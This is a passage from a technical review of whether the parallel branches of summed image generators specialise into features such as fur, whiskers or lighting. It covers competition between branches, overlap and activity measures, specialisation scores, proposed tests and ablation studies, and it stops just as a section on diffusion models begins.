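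The discriminator is more likely to disrupt the division into modes. With known targets and a squared loss, the modes are fixed properties of the data, and an error in one mode doesn't affect the correction for another. A discriminator links different pixels and changes as it learns, so the patterns the branches compete for may shift during training. A branch that leads on one pattern early on may then have no lead on the pattern that replaces it. None of these papers tests competition between branches under an adversarial loss.

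### One winner per mode

If the race does take place in the image generator, with small enough steps and unequal enough starting weights, each mode will have one dominant branch. However, Shi and colleagues say that separate modes will not, in general, prefer different branches, so one branch may dominate several modes.

Kleinman and colleagues stopped one of two four-layer branches from learning for the first 150 rounds of training. During that time the other branch learned all the modes, and it kept them after the block ended. A block of the same length in the middle of training affected only the four weakest modes, which the network had not yet learned, and a late block changed almost nothing. In another experiment, they blocked one branch at the start and also prevented the other from carrying the second-strongest mode. The blocked branch later learned that mode and no others. So a branch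 that falls behind can still end up with an exclusive role if the other branch leaves a mode unlearned.

Random starting weights usually scatter the modes across branches instead. When Shi and colleagues trained their seven-layer branches from two different sets of random weights, the strongest modes went to different branches in the two runs. Nothing in the data tied a mode to a particular branch or to another mode.

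This is a serious gap in the theory if we want it to explain a fur component. Whiskers and tufts of fur occur in slightly different places in every photograph, so a linear network would need many modes to draw them. Suppose fur takes up ten modes and each goes to one of nine branches at random. The probability that a single branch gets all ten is $1/9^9$, about one in 390 million. Even with three modes, it is only 1 in 81. Competition would still assign each mode to one branch, but the printed components would show fur spread over several branches.

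Random scattering doesn't explain the silent branches in Brokman and Gilboa's classifier either. With 100 modes scattered among nine branches, the chance that a particular branch wins none is $(8/9)^{100}$, or less than 1 in 100,000, and photographs contain far more than 100 modes. A general head start would explain silent branches better, because a branch that starts stronger on most modes can win many of them and leave another branch with none. But such a branch would collect all sorts of modes, not just those people would call fur. Something else has to keep related modes together, such as limits on what one branch can represent or photographs whose features separate naturally into groups.

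## How to measure specialisation

Competition between branches can end with an even split, a single winner or winners scattered across the modes, and nine printed components are too few to tell these outcomes apart. Brokman and Gilboa therefore also calculate how much the branches' responses overlap and how many branches are active. Both measures are useful, but a network can score well on them even if its branches haven't specialised.

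### Overlap between branches

Put the branches' outputs in a table $F$ with a row for each branch and a column for each input, so that $F_{k,j} = v_k(x_j)$. Brokman and Gilboa multiply this response matrix by its transpose:

$$(FF^{T})_{kl} = \sum_j v_k(x_j)\,v_l(x_j)$$

Each diagonal entry is the total squared response of one branch. An off-diagonal entry is large if two branches respond strongly, and with the same sign, to the same inputs. Brokman and Gilboa describe the off-diagonal entries as generally low in toy networks with ten branches. They print the matrices for classifiers with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 branches, but not for the image generators.

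They call the product a covariance matrix. To get a covariance, however, you first have to subtract each branch's average response (this is called centring), and their formula leaves that step out. Suppose two branches respond to four inputs with (1, 0.25, 0.25, 0) and (0, 0.25, 0.25, 1), which is roughly the shared solution to the V-shaped problem. Their overlap is 0.125, compared with 1.125 on the diagonal. Dividing one by the other gives a cosine similarity of 0.11, so the branches look almost unrelated. But each branch has an average response of 0.375, and after subtracting it the ordinary correlation is

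$$\frac{-0.4375}{0.5625} \approx -0.78$$

So whether these branches have "low correlation" depends on centring. Their correlation is strongly negative because one is above its average when the other is below. The table compares this pair with three others.

| Responses of the two branches | Cosine (not centred) | Correlation (centred) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.25, 0.25, 0) and (0, 0.25, 0.25, 1) | 0.11 | −0.78 |
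| (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5, 1) | 0 | −0.82 |
| (0.51, 0.49, 0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51, 0.49, 0.51) | 0.999 | −1 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 |

The second pair is roughly the unshared solution to the V-shaped problem. Its branches differ from those of the shared solution in how specialised they are, yet the two measures barely change. The third pair shares every job almost equally, but its correlation is −1 because the outputs always add up to 1, so when one rises the other falls by the same amount. The cosine gives the right result for that pair but the wrong one for the last pair, whose branches are uncorrelated but not specialised.

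Differences in response size can also make branches look more specialised than they are. If one branch responds with 1 to all four inputs and another with 0.05, their overlap is 0.2 and the largest diagonal entry is 4, so a plot of the matrix would show their overlap as a pale square. But their cosine is 1, because the weaker branch's responses are a scaled-down copy of the stronger one's.

In a generator, each response is a 256 × 256 picture in three colours, or 196,608 numbers. Two pictures of independent random noise would typically have a cosine of about 0.002 in size, so a low overlap between components is easy to achieve. Two branches that drew alternate whiskers on the same cheek would also have no overlap, because they never change the same pixel. You could detect this by dividing the picture into patches and comparing the energy (the sum of the squared changes) that each branch puts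 into each patch. But a branch that drew whiskers would then also overlap with one that drew the fur behind them, so no single patch size works for every job.

### How many branches are active

Brokman and Gilboa count branch $k$ as active if

$$\|F_k\| \ge 0.1 \,\max_l \|F_l\|$$

where $\|F_k\|$ is the square root of the branch's total squared response. A tenth of the norm is a hundredth of the energy, so a silent branch has less than 1 per cent of the energy of the strongest one.

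This rule can miss a branch that makes a small but important change to the image. Suppose a whisker branch changes 0.5 per cent of the pixels and a colour branch changes all of them, each pixel by the same amount. The whisker branch's norm is then $\sqrt{0.005} \approx 0.07$ times the colour branch's, so the rule classifies the whisker branch as silent, even though the cat would lose its whiskers without it.

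Branches can also count as active when their outputs cancel out. For example, two branches that add +5 and −5 to every output have no effect on the total, but they raise the threshold for the rest. Jeffares and colleagues found such opposite shifts in jointly trained networks. Subtracting each branch's average output before calculating the norms would remove them.

A sharp threshold also hides how unequal the active branches are. An alternative is to calculate an effective number of branches from their energies $e_k$:

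$$\frac{\left(\sum_k e_k\right)^2}{\sum_k e_k^2}$$

This measure gives 3 when three branches are equally strong and the other six have no output. If one branch has an energy of 1 and eight others have 0.02 each, it gives about 1.3, whereas the 10 per cent rule counts all nine as active. Neither number measures what the branches do. Nine branches that each drew the whole cat at a ninth of its strength would all be active without being specialised.

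### When the jobs are known

With a list of jobs, it is possible to test whether knowing the job tells you which branch will do it. Mittal and colleagues did this for their modules, which have activation probabilities. With $R$ rules and $R$ modules, their scores for idle modules and for poor specialisation include

$$C = 1 - R\,\min_m p(m)$$

$$S = 1 - \frac{1}{\log R}\sum_{m,r} p(m,r)\log\frac{p(m,r)}{p(m)\,p(r)}$$

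where $p(m)$ is how much of the time module $m$ is active and $p(m,r)$ is how often it is active together with rule $r$. Zero is the best value for both. Here is what the formulas give for four modules and four equally common rules:

| Division of work | Idleness $C$ | Poor specialisation $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| Each module handles its own rule | 0 | 0 |
| All modules share every rule equally | 0 | 1 |
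| One module is idle and another handles two rules | 1 | 0.25 |
| One module does everything | 1 | 1 |

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models on tasks with 2 to 32 rules. Modules that had to learn how to divide the work specialised better than modules activated at random, but they remained far from a perfect division, and the problem grew with the number of rules. This was true even when the network chose its modules using only the identity of the rule.

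To use these scores on a summed generator, you could replace the activation probabilities with each branch's share of the energy in each job. Branches whose outputs cancel each other would then receive large shares for output that never appears in the picture. The scores would also depend on how finely the list divides the jobs.

### Two modules and two digits

Béna and Goodman (*Nature Communications*, 2025) avoided having to list jobs by designing a task with two obvious ones. Their two modules have to recognise two handwritten digits, and each needs only one bit of information from the other. The modules are recurrent networks, which update their own activity over several time steps.

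They controlled how separate the modules were by varying $p$, the fraction of possible connections between them. A standard measure of structural separation, $Q$, compares the connections within modules with the number expected from random wiring. For two equal modules,

$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

so $Q$ is 0 when every connection between the modules is present and approaches 0.5 as the connections disappear.

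Their measures of specialisation all start from a score $\mathcal{M}(m,k)$ for how strongly module $m$ is linked to digit $k$. They rescale it so that the baseline $b$ becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1, and then take differences:

$$\bar{\mathcal{M}} = \frac{\mathcal{M}-b}{1-b}, \qquad \mathcal{F}^m = \bar{\mathcal{M}}(m,0)-\bar{\mathcal{M}}(m,1), \qquad \mathcal{F} = \frac{|\mathcal{F}^0-\mathcal{F}^1|}{2}$$

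A module's activity might be enough to identify one digit 95 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent of the time. If guessing succeeds 10 per cent of the time, the rescaled scores are 0.94 and 0.44, and the difference is 0.5. If the other module has the reverse preference, the specialisation of the whole network is also 0.5.

The score $\mathcal{M}$ comes from one of three tests. In probing, Béna and Goodman freeze the trained network and train a small additional network to name a digit from one module's activity. A good result shows that the module contains the information, but not that the rest of the network uses it. This problem appeared in their 2021 preprint, where a retrained output layer could name the digits very well even from a module with random, untrained weights. They had to pass the module's output through only five neurons to make the test informative. A probe on a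 generator could mislead in the same way, since it might well identify a cat's breed from a component that adds only fur.

The ablation test trains one output network to read both modules and then masks one of them. A module counts as specialised in a digit if masking it ruins recognition of that digit but not the other. If both modules carry information about both digits, masking either may do little harm, in which case the test links neither module to a digit. Masking can also cause damage unrelated to what the module carries. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that setting activity to zero, or to its average, can push a network into states it never normally enters.

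The correlation test holds one digit fixed while varying the other. A specialist's activity should hardly change while its own digit is fixed. The baseline is the average correlation over all pairs of digits. Without this baseline, a module that barely responded to anything would look like a specialist in both digits.

All three tests take a difference, so they cannot distinguish a module that handles both digits perfectly from one that handles neither, since each scores 0. Béna and Goodman checked the raw scores in the preprint to make sure this was not distorting their results.

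### What made the modules specialise

In the preprint, two of the measures began to rise when fewer than 1 per cent of the possible connections were present, which corresponds to $Q$ above about 0.49. The third, based on which weights are needed for a digit, rose substantially only from about $Q = 0.4$, or 11 per cent of the connections. The published study replaced the third measure with ablation and gives no threshold of 0.49. It reports only weak specialisation even at $Q$ above 0.4, followed by a sharp rise near the maximum. The preprint's modules had 100 neurons each, whereas those in the main published comparison had 25.

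Specialisation also depended on the input data. When Béna and Goodman made the two digits more likely to be equal, specialisation fell, because recognising one digit then revealed much about the other. When they replaced the digits with letters and drew each module's letters from a different set, specialisation rose. They compare this with natural scenes, where a horse is likely to have a green background and a car a grey one. Fur and whiskers are a difficult case because nearly every cat has both, though their colour and shape can vary separately.

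Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, reach a stricter version of this conclusion for linear networks. Their data mix features that many items share, such as "red" or "large", with features unique to one item. A module learned the shared features cleanly only if the design kept every unique feature out of both its input and its output. In their example, a module meant to detect red learns something else if many of the red things it sees carry a Ferrari logo. The researchers also trained image networks on rows of three handwritten digits. A network with separate pathways for the individual digits and for the whole number, from 0 to 999, recognised digits in new pictures much better than a network that mixed the two. The designers assigned each pathway its job, so this experiment shows the benefit of separation but doesn't show that branches separate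 by themselves.

In Béna and Goodman's networks, having fewer neurons per module or fewer connections between modules increased specialisation, though which mattered more depended on the wiring. A narrow layer after each module also increased it. Brokman and Gilboa's branches are slim versions of a larger generator, so it would be worth training the same generator with wider branches to see whether they specialise less.

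Recent evidence on the effect of resource limits comes from a network without branches. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained one network on five calculations, such as $a+b$ and $a^2$, with a penalty on large weights that pushes many of them towards zero. They scored how concentrated each weight's importance was on particular calculations. In the deepest layer they measured, the median score after training was 0.277 without the penalty and 0.883 with a fairly strong one. When they silenced all but the weights that mattered most for one calculation, the network could still do that calculation but became worse at the others. This tests whether a part is enough for its job, not whether the job fails without it. A comparable test on the generator would be to add a single component to the base image and see whether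 its supposed feature appears.

Béna and Goodman found that two modules specialised more when both fed a common output layer than when the more confident module alone determined the output. This goes against the expectation that competition produces specialists. In the competitive design, one module often made the decisions and had to recognise both digits, while its partner supplied context. Supplying context is arguably a specialism too, but the measures are not designed to detect it. The finding is encouraging for generators that add up their branches, although a plain sum can't weight the branches differently, as a trained output layer can.

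Specialisation also changed from one time step to the next. When many connections linked the modules, it dropped as soon as they communicated. With noisy digits it kept falling, because the modules benefited from exchanging more information. When a digit appeared late, the module meant for it began to process the other digit in the meantime. Brokman and Gilboa's branches cannot exchange information before the sum, so communication should not reduce their specialisation in this way. But a branch could have different roles in pictures of dogs and cats, and averaging over all the pictures would hide the difference.

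### Tests for fur, whiskers and lighting

None of these measures is enough to justify calling a component "whiskers". That would take at least five further tests. The tests below are proposals, because nobody appears to have run any of them on the components of a plain summed generator. The closest existing work is Kadar and Gilboa's comparison of training runs, but it concerned a branch with an assigned role.

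For features with a definite place, such as eyes, the obvious test is to compare a component with an outline of the part. *GAN Dissection* (2018) did this for single units inside ordinary image generators. It marks the pixels where a unit is strongly active and calculates

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels where the unit is active and the part is present}}{\text{pixels where at least one of these is true}}$$

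over many generated pictures. By this method, 31 of the 512 units in one layer of a dining-room generator matched tables or parts of tables. Components have positive and negative values of very different sizes, so energy may suit them better than a cut-off. If the eyes cover 4 per cent of the picture and contain 20 per cent of a component's energy, the component is five times as concentrated there as chance would predict. The test should also record what share of all the branches' energy in the eyes comes from this one, since several branches could be equally concentrated there.

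The animals are centred in the photographs, so their eyes appear in similar places, which could make this test's score misleading. A good control is to repeat the test with the outline of a different cat's eyes. If the score hardly drops, the component responds to a position in the frame rather than to the eyes. Whiskers and fur have no simple outlines, so people would have to mark them by hand.

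Light has no outline, but researchers could measure it by photographing the same face under several lamps, with polarising filters on the lamp and the lens to separate the shine from the rest of the light. Turning one filter at right angles to the other removes most of the mirror-like reflection, so the difference between photographs taken with the filters crossed and uncrossed is roughly the specular light. A specular component should change in proportion to this difference, while a texture component should change little. A new lamp also alters the input photograph, so any branch that copies its input will change too. The comparison therefore has to include all nine components and the base image.

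The third test is whether the same components return after training from new random weights. Since the numbering of the branches is arbitrary, you first have to pair the branches of the two runs. Run both generators on the same photographs, calculate the similarity $C_{kl}$ between component $k$ of one run and component $l$ of the other, and choose the pairing $\pi$ that gives the largest total:

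$$\max_{\pi} \sum_k C_{k,\pi(k)}$$

An efficient procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds this best assignment without trying every possibility. Here is a small example with three branches.

| | Run B, branch 1 | Run B, branch 2 | Run B, branch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, branch 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Run A, branch 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Run A, branch 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The best assignment matches run A's branches 1, 2 and 3 with the other run's branches 2, 1 and 3, for a total similarity of 2.2. Matching the most similar pair first, at 0.9, gives a total of only 1.7 because it leaves run A's branch 2 with a poor match.

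Researchers already use this method to compare sparse autoencoders, the kind of network Bozoukov used on InceptionV1. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) used it to find that two autoencoders, identical except for their random starting weights, shared only 42 per cent of their features. *PhysSAE* (2026) treats an average similarity of about 0.35 between matched features as low consistency. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) took each feature's nearest match instead and obtained nearly the same pairs. Taking the nearest match is riskier with so few branches, because two branches can have the same nearest match, as branches 1 and 2 of run A do here.

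Even unrelated components will show some similarity when an algorithm can choose the best of 362,880 pairings. One remedy is to choose the pairing on one set of photographs and measure the similarity on another. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses a related check, matching features by their directions and then testing whether they respond alike across inputs. The plainer version of the generator would also be best for this measurement, because in the other version each branch receives its own band of detail, and the components might match across runs only because the bands do.

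The names need a test of their own. Several people who don't know what the generator is supposed to have learned could each look at a component in many photographs and choose a name for it. Their agreement should count only to the extent that it exceeds chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the proportion of judgements on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the proportion expected by chance. If they agree on 60 per cent and use nine names equally often, $p_e$ is 11 per cent and $\kappa$ is 0.55. Raters can still agree on a wrong name, for instance by calling every faint pattern "texture", so a second group could test the names by using them to predict where each component will be strong in new photographs. Whether names survive retraining is an open question for sparse autoencoders as well, according to *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*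 (2026).

Finally, all these results need a comparison with a method that cannot recognise anything. Splitting the finished picture $f$ by spatial frequency (how finely its brightness varies) would serve well. If $G_k f$ is the picture after blurring of strength $k$, with $G_0 f = f$, the bands

$$b_k = G_{k-1}f - G_k f, \qquad k = 1, \dots, 9$$

add up to the picture minus its most blurred copy, just as the nine components add up to the picture minus the base image. The bands would go through the same tests, and raters would see them mixed in with the real components. They would be perfectly reproducible across training runs if the pictures were the same, so reproducibility alone can't establish semantic specialisation. Some raters would probably call the finest band "whiskers" or "fur".

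These bands don't distinguish between colours, so they are too weak a baseline for the hue components. A stronger baseline would fit each component with the best fixed filter, one that can also mix colour channels, and report how much of the component's energy the filter reproduces in new photographs. Such a filter responds identically to an eye and a dark spot of the same size and colour, so it could not account for a component that reliably brightens eyes but not such spots.

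## What ablations show

An ablation removes or changes one part of a system to find out what depended on it. You can alter a branch of a summed generator after training to test what it contributes to the picture. You can also retrain the generator without an ingredient, such as the smoothing network, to test whether the branches need it to specialise. Brokman and Gilboa did some of both, but they present the results as pictures without scores.

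### Turning components up and down

To see what a finished component does, Brokman and Gilboa varied its strength in the generated image. With $s$ for the strength, the altered picture is

$$f_s(x) = f(x) + (s-1)\,v_k(x)$$

Multiplying a component by $s$ leaves it unchanged at $s = 1$, removes it at $s = 0$ and doubles it at $s = 2$. The paper includes such sweeps for make-up and lighting in faces, and for fur and the "comic-like-celluloid" component in animals.

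According to *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), ablation, or deleting part of a network, is unreliable in language models because other parts can compensate, making the deleted part look less important than it was. This can't happen in a trained sum of branches because each branch computes its component from its own input. Deleting one component therefore leaves the other eight unchanged.

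A sweep reliably shows what a component contains, but it doesn't show that the other branches lack the same content. Suppose the branches together add 0.4 to the redness of the lips. The table gives the total when one make-up component is swept, for three ways of dividing this contribution among the branches.

| Division of the lip colour | Component deleted | Unchanged | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
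| One branch adds 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Two branches add 0.2 each | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| The swept branch adds 0.6, another subtracts 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The lips turn visibly redder in every row, so a viewer would call the component "make-up" each time. In the second row, sweeping the other branch would give the same pictures. A viewer can distinguish the three cases from the deletion column, but only by measuring the colour, because the base image already contains a blurred patch of lipstick. The lips therefore stay somewhat red even after the deletion of a branch that held all the added colour.

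The last row has a parallel in language models. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the strength of an important component in steps instead of only deleting it. Of the 81 later parts they tested, 52 opposed the component roughly in proportion to its strength. These parts already opposed it in the intact model, and deletion released that opposition. A branch that subtracts 0.2 from the lips would be exposed in the same way. Someone who saw only the picture after the deletion might think the generator had a branch for pale lips.

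### Sorting components into two textures

Brokman and Gilboa also summed different subsets of the components to get two pictures with different types of texture, which they show for cats and wild animals. This lets someone editing an image strengthen one texture without the other. It also suggests that a texture can be spread over several branches, because if each texture had its own branch, there would be no need to sum components.

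The two-group split is weaker evidence of specialisation than the sweeps. Nine components can be divided into two groups in 255 ways, and someone who tries several will probably find one that looks like a split between two textures. In the version with the smoothing network, each branch also receives its own band of detail, so a group of fine bands and a group of coarse bands would look like different textures regardless of what the branches had learned. Adding up the bands in the same two groups would show how much of the separation existed before the branches processed them.

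### Training without the smoothing network

In the most important ablation in the 2022 work, Brokman and Gilboa trained a plainer version of the generator without the smoothing network. They gave every branch the same photograph and used a Gaussian blur as the base image. The components were similar to the full generator's but lower in quality.

This result is the main evidence that branches don't need different inputs to produce different components. It also counts against the fluctuating base image as a cause of specialisation, because a fixed Gaussian blur doesn't change during training.

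The ablation doesn't rule out a simple division by scale, however. The full photograph contains every band, and a branch can learn a filter that picks one out. The components could then look alike in both versions because the branches do the filtering that the smoothing network did before.

The retraining also changed two things at once, the inputs and the base image:

| | Learned base image | Gaussian base image |
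|---|---|---|
| Each branch receives its own band | Better components | Not reported |
| Every branch receives the whole photograph | Not reported | Similar components, lower quality |

The loss of quality could come from either change. Comparing two runs that differ only in the base image would separate the effects. Brokman and Gilboa don't define quality or measure the similarity, so readers have to compare the rows of pictures by eye. The pictures cover cats, dogs and wild animals but not people, so there is no evidence that the lighting and make-up components remain without the bands.

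### A branch for the difference between two classes

Kadar and colleagues went the other way in 2023 and added ingredients that push the branches into roles. They wanted a map of whatever distinguishes two classes of pictures, using only a label for each whole picture. They gave their branches extra connections that carry fine detail from the early layers to the late ones, reserved branch 1 for the class difference, and randomly blended the outputs of the others. With $\psi_i^y$ for what branch $i$ draws in the style of class $y$, where $y$ is 0 or 1, the training picture for that class is

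$$\hat{x}^y = \psi_1^y + \sum_{i=2}^{N} \Big[\psi_i^{1-y} + \alpha_i\,\big(\psi_i^y - \psi_i^{1-y}\big)\Big]$$

The system draws new random numbers $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for every batch of pictures. Suppose branch 2 gives a pixel the value 0.6 for class 0 and 0.2 for class 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, the branch contributes 0.56 to the class 0 picture, and if $\alpha$ is 0.1, it contributes 0.24. The branches don't receive $\alpha$, so no other branch can correct for this variation. On average it adds a squared error of $d^2/12$, where $d$ is the difference between the two values. Making the values equal removes the error and leaves branch 1 to produce the difference between the classes.

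Blending alone doesn't determine what branch 1 produces. Suppose a car adds 0.5 to a pixel. Branch 1 can contribute 0.5 to pictures with cars and nothing to the others, or it can contribute nothing to pictures with cars and −0.5 to the others while the remaining branches always produce the car. The finished pictures are the same. To keep irrelevant detail out of branch 1, Kadar and colleagues added a sparsity loss, the sum of the branch's absolute pixel values. But this loss is 0.5 for both versions of the car if it weights the two classes equally. In the 2024 system, Kadar and Gilboa removed this ambiguity by setting branch 1 to zero for the class the picture doesn't belong to. They show that the cars come out more clearly with this change.

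The clearest demonstration uses artificial pictures, each with a background of smoothed noise and a dark circle or rectangle that may contain a white rectangle. Kadar and colleagues divided such pictures into classes in two ways. Branch 1 isolated the white rectangle when the classes differed in whether it was present, and emphasised the dark shape when they differed in that shape. The pictures had the same ingredients in both experiments, so the labels must have determined what the branch drew.

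The other experiments use real images:

| Images | Classes | What branch 1 emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | With and without a tumour | Tumours |
| Aerial photographs | With and without cars | Mostly the areas with cars |
| Aerial photographs | With and without planes | Planes |
| Portraits | Women and men | Make-up, hair and jewellery in women; beards, eyebrows and hair in men |

The system had no labels marking where a tumour or a car was. The brain scans come with expert outlines of the tumours, and the aerial photographs come with boxes around the objects. Kadar and colleagues could have scored how well branch 1 matched these outlines and boxes, but they show examples instead.

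The portraits also show that a branch can have a well-defined job without being limited to one nameable part. Branch 1 combines make-up with jewellery because both help to tell the groups apart. Kadar and colleagues picture five components but describe the first, saying little about the other four except that they have less to do with the class. We therefore can't tell from this work whether branches without an assigned role took up separate jobs.

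### One, two and five branches

Kadar and colleagues also varied the number of branches. They compared one, two and five on artificial pictures and portraits, and scored how closely the output matched the original photograph by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{(\text{range of pixel values})^2}{\text{mean squared error}}$$

Pixel values run from −1 to 1, a range of 2, so a mean squared error of 0.004 gives a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 30 decibels, and halving the error adds about 3. More branches gave a higher PSNR. This wasn't just because the network had more weights, since a single large branch with about as many weights as the five together did even worse.

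They attribute the gain to specialisation, with each branch complementing the others. But PSNR measures only how accurately the finished picture is reconstructed, so five branches that each drew a fifth of everything would score the same as five specialists whose outputs added up to the same picture. Several small networks may be easier to train than one large one, which is closer to the explanation Kadar and Gilboa gave in 2024 for a similar result. They found that two branches reconstructed animals and portraits less well than a larger number did, and produced pictures that were worse at fooling the classifier. They attribute the improvement with more generators to greater capacity and more stable training, but they stopped those runs after 150,000 steps, before training had converged.

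The sparsity loss may also have handicapped the single-branch runs. With one branch there is nothing to blend, and the loss applies to the whole picture instead of a map of differences. It would then pull every pixel towards zero, which is mid-grey on this scale, and directly lower the PSNR. Kadar and colleagues don't say whether they switched it off. If they didn't, it would have affected the large branch too, and that branch's poor result would be weak evidence about the value of branching.

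### A separation loss with gaps

The 2023 system has a loss meant to leave one dominant branch at each pixel. It squares the difference between the sum of the squared outputs and the square of their sum. Expanding the square shows what the loss measures at a single pixel:

$$\sum_i \psi_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i \psi_i\Big)^2 = -2 \sum_{i<j} \psi_i \psi_j$$

With two branches, the right-hand side is $-2\psi_1\psi_2$, which is zero only if at least one of them contributes nothing. With three or more, positive and negative products can cancel. Take the values 1, 1 and −0.5. Their squares add up to 2.25, and their sum is 1.5, whose square is also 2.25. The penalty is zero although all three branches are active. (These values add up to more than the maximum of 1, but 0.6, 0.6 and −0.3 have the same property and give an allowed pixel value of 0.9.)

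For three branches and a fixed total, the splits with zero penalty form a circle. Only three points on the circle have a single active branch, and at least two branches share the pixel everywhere else. The gradient of the loss is zero all along the circle, so once the branches reach a shared split, this loss doesn't push them away from it. Five branches can cancel in even more ways. The loss therefore doesn't limit each pixel to one active branch in the five-branch system, though it can still discourage several branches from adding similar positive values.

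Squaring each product before adding them up would close the gap:

$$\sum_{i<j} (\psi_i \psi_j)^2$$

For 1, 1 and −0.5 this gives 1.5, and it is zero only when at most one branch is active. *Decomposer Networks* (2025), which also sums the outputs of several branches, uses a related penalty. For each pair of components, it multiplies their values pixel by pixel, adds up the products over the whole picture and squares the total. Squaring prevents one pair from cancelling another, but products at different pixels can still cancel within a pair. For example, components with values (1, 1) and (1, −1) on two pixels have no penalty, even though both are active at both pixels.

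Kadar and colleagues give no formula for the term meant to keep the other branches equally strong, and their total loss doesn't include it. Requiring equal energy wouldn't rule out branch 1 producing the whole image, because the other branches would then all have zero energy.

Kadar and colleagues report no comparison with these extra losses switched off, so we can't tell whether branches would specialise without them. The separation loss also favours a different kind of division from the one seen in the 2022 faces. If it worked perfectly, each pixel would belong to one branch, so a component for lighting could not overlap with one for skin texture. The 2022 faces appear to have such overlapping components, which the loss would penalise wherever both brightened the same patch of skin.

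In 2024, Kadar and Gilboa ran something closer to an ablation. They tried to replace blending with a loss on the difference between a branch's outputs for the two classes, but the branches often ended up outputting almost nothing. A branch that outputs nothing makes that difference zero, but it also satisfies the blending condition, so it isn't obvious why blending worked better. The comparison shows that training methods with the same aim can lead branches to contribute very different amounts to the image.

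### Scoring a subtraction

Kadar and Gilboa did score one test on finished components. They gradually subtracted the class-specific component from the photograph,

$$x_\beta = x - \beta\,\psi_1$$

and measured how often a classifier still recognised the animal as $\beta$ rose from 0 to 1. The area under the accuracy curve summarises the result. It is 1 if the subtraction never causes a mistake, and about 0.67 if accuracy falls in a straight line from 100 per cent to guessing among three classes.

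The area for the animal photographs was 0.754. Components made by weighting the photograph with several standard heatmaps, which mark the pixels that matter to a classifier, gave 0.907 at best, and random weights gave 0.993. So the component contains much of what the classifier uses, as expected, because training rewarded the system for changing the classifier's decision.

The component also depends on the classifier used in training. When Kadar and Gilboa trained with a ResNet18, the area was 0.61 for that classifier but 0.871 for a simpler one. Training with the simpler classifier reversed the pattern, giving 0.546 for the simpler one and 0.917 for the ResNet18. Part of what branch 1 removes is thus specific to how one network recognises animals. A person looking at the component might see fur and eyes but not notice this dependence.

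The test scores the class as a whole, so it doesn't show whether missing fur or missing eyes caused the classifier to fail. Subtracting the full component didn't leave a neutral animal. The classifier's average answer sometimes shifted towards one of the other classes.

### Ablations still to run

Each retraining comparison needs repeated runs that start from different random weights. Without them, nobody can tell whether two versions differ more than two runs of the same version do. Three runs with the smoothing network and three without would give three pairs of runs within each version and nine pairs across them. If the components matched as well across versions as within them, the claim that different inputs aren't required would be much stronger.

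Nobody has reported training the 2022 generator without its base image. Such a run would show whether so many components consist of detail only because the blurred base image already supplies the rest. It would need another way to keep the output faithful to the input, such as the cycle loss. The 2023 system has no base image, but its reconstruction, separation and sparsity losses could also affect how the branches divide the picture. Retraining the 2022 generator on cats alone would also be informative, because it had labels for cats, dogs and wild animals, and the artificial pictures show how strongly class labels can steer a branch when the training method is built to use them.

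The most direct way to test whether a branch specialises in whiskers would be to delete each branch in turn and score every part of the animal. *GAN Dissection* did this for groups of units inside a generator of church scenes. After switching off units linked to trees, it used a segmentation network to measure how much of each picture still showed trees. The more units it removed, the more the trees shrank, while the buildings remained. *GAN Dissection* also found that objects tend to depend on more than one unit, so deleting a single branch may not be enough to remove the whiskers.

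Suppose two branches each add whiskers with a contrast of 0.15, and a detector recognises whiskers at a contrast of 0.1 or more. Deleting either branch leaves the detector's score unchanged, and deleting both brings it to zero. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models by removing a known set of components and then looking for others that have become important. A generator that sums its components makes an exhaustive search possible. Nine components have only 512 subsets, and once the generator has computed the components for a photograph, each altered picture requires only addition.

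A part detector might also fail just because removing a component makes the picture look unnatural. One check would be to subtract from the same picture the component that the branch produced for a different cat, scaled to the same energy. If that lowered the whisker score as much, the drop would reflect general damage to the picture and not the loss of this cat's whiskers.

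## Related specialisation in diffusion models

Brokman and Gilboa's generator produces an image in a single pass. Diffusion models, now the dominant type of image generator, build an image over many steps, and some also divide the work among parallel parts. One approach averages several predictions from a single network. Another sends each patch of the image to a few small networks chosen from a larger set.

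### Removing noise step by step

To train a diffusion model, engineers mix a photograph $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$$

As $t$ rises, $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so $x_t$ ranges from an almost clean photograph to almost pure noise. The network estimates the noise from $x_t$ and $t$, and the loss is the squared error of that estimate. If $a_t$ is 0.64, for example, a pixel of brightness 0.5 with noise of 1 becomes $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 1 = 1.0$. A correct estimate of the noise also gives the clean pixel, because $(1.0 - 0.6 \times 1)/0.8 = 0.5$. Some models therefore predict the clean photograph directly.

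The model generates a picture by starting from pure noise, then repeatedly estimating the noise and removing a little of it. A very noisy image could have come from many different photographs, so the squared loss favours their average, which is a blur. Each step leaves fewer possibilities, so broad shapes appear early and fine detail late.

### One network with several codes

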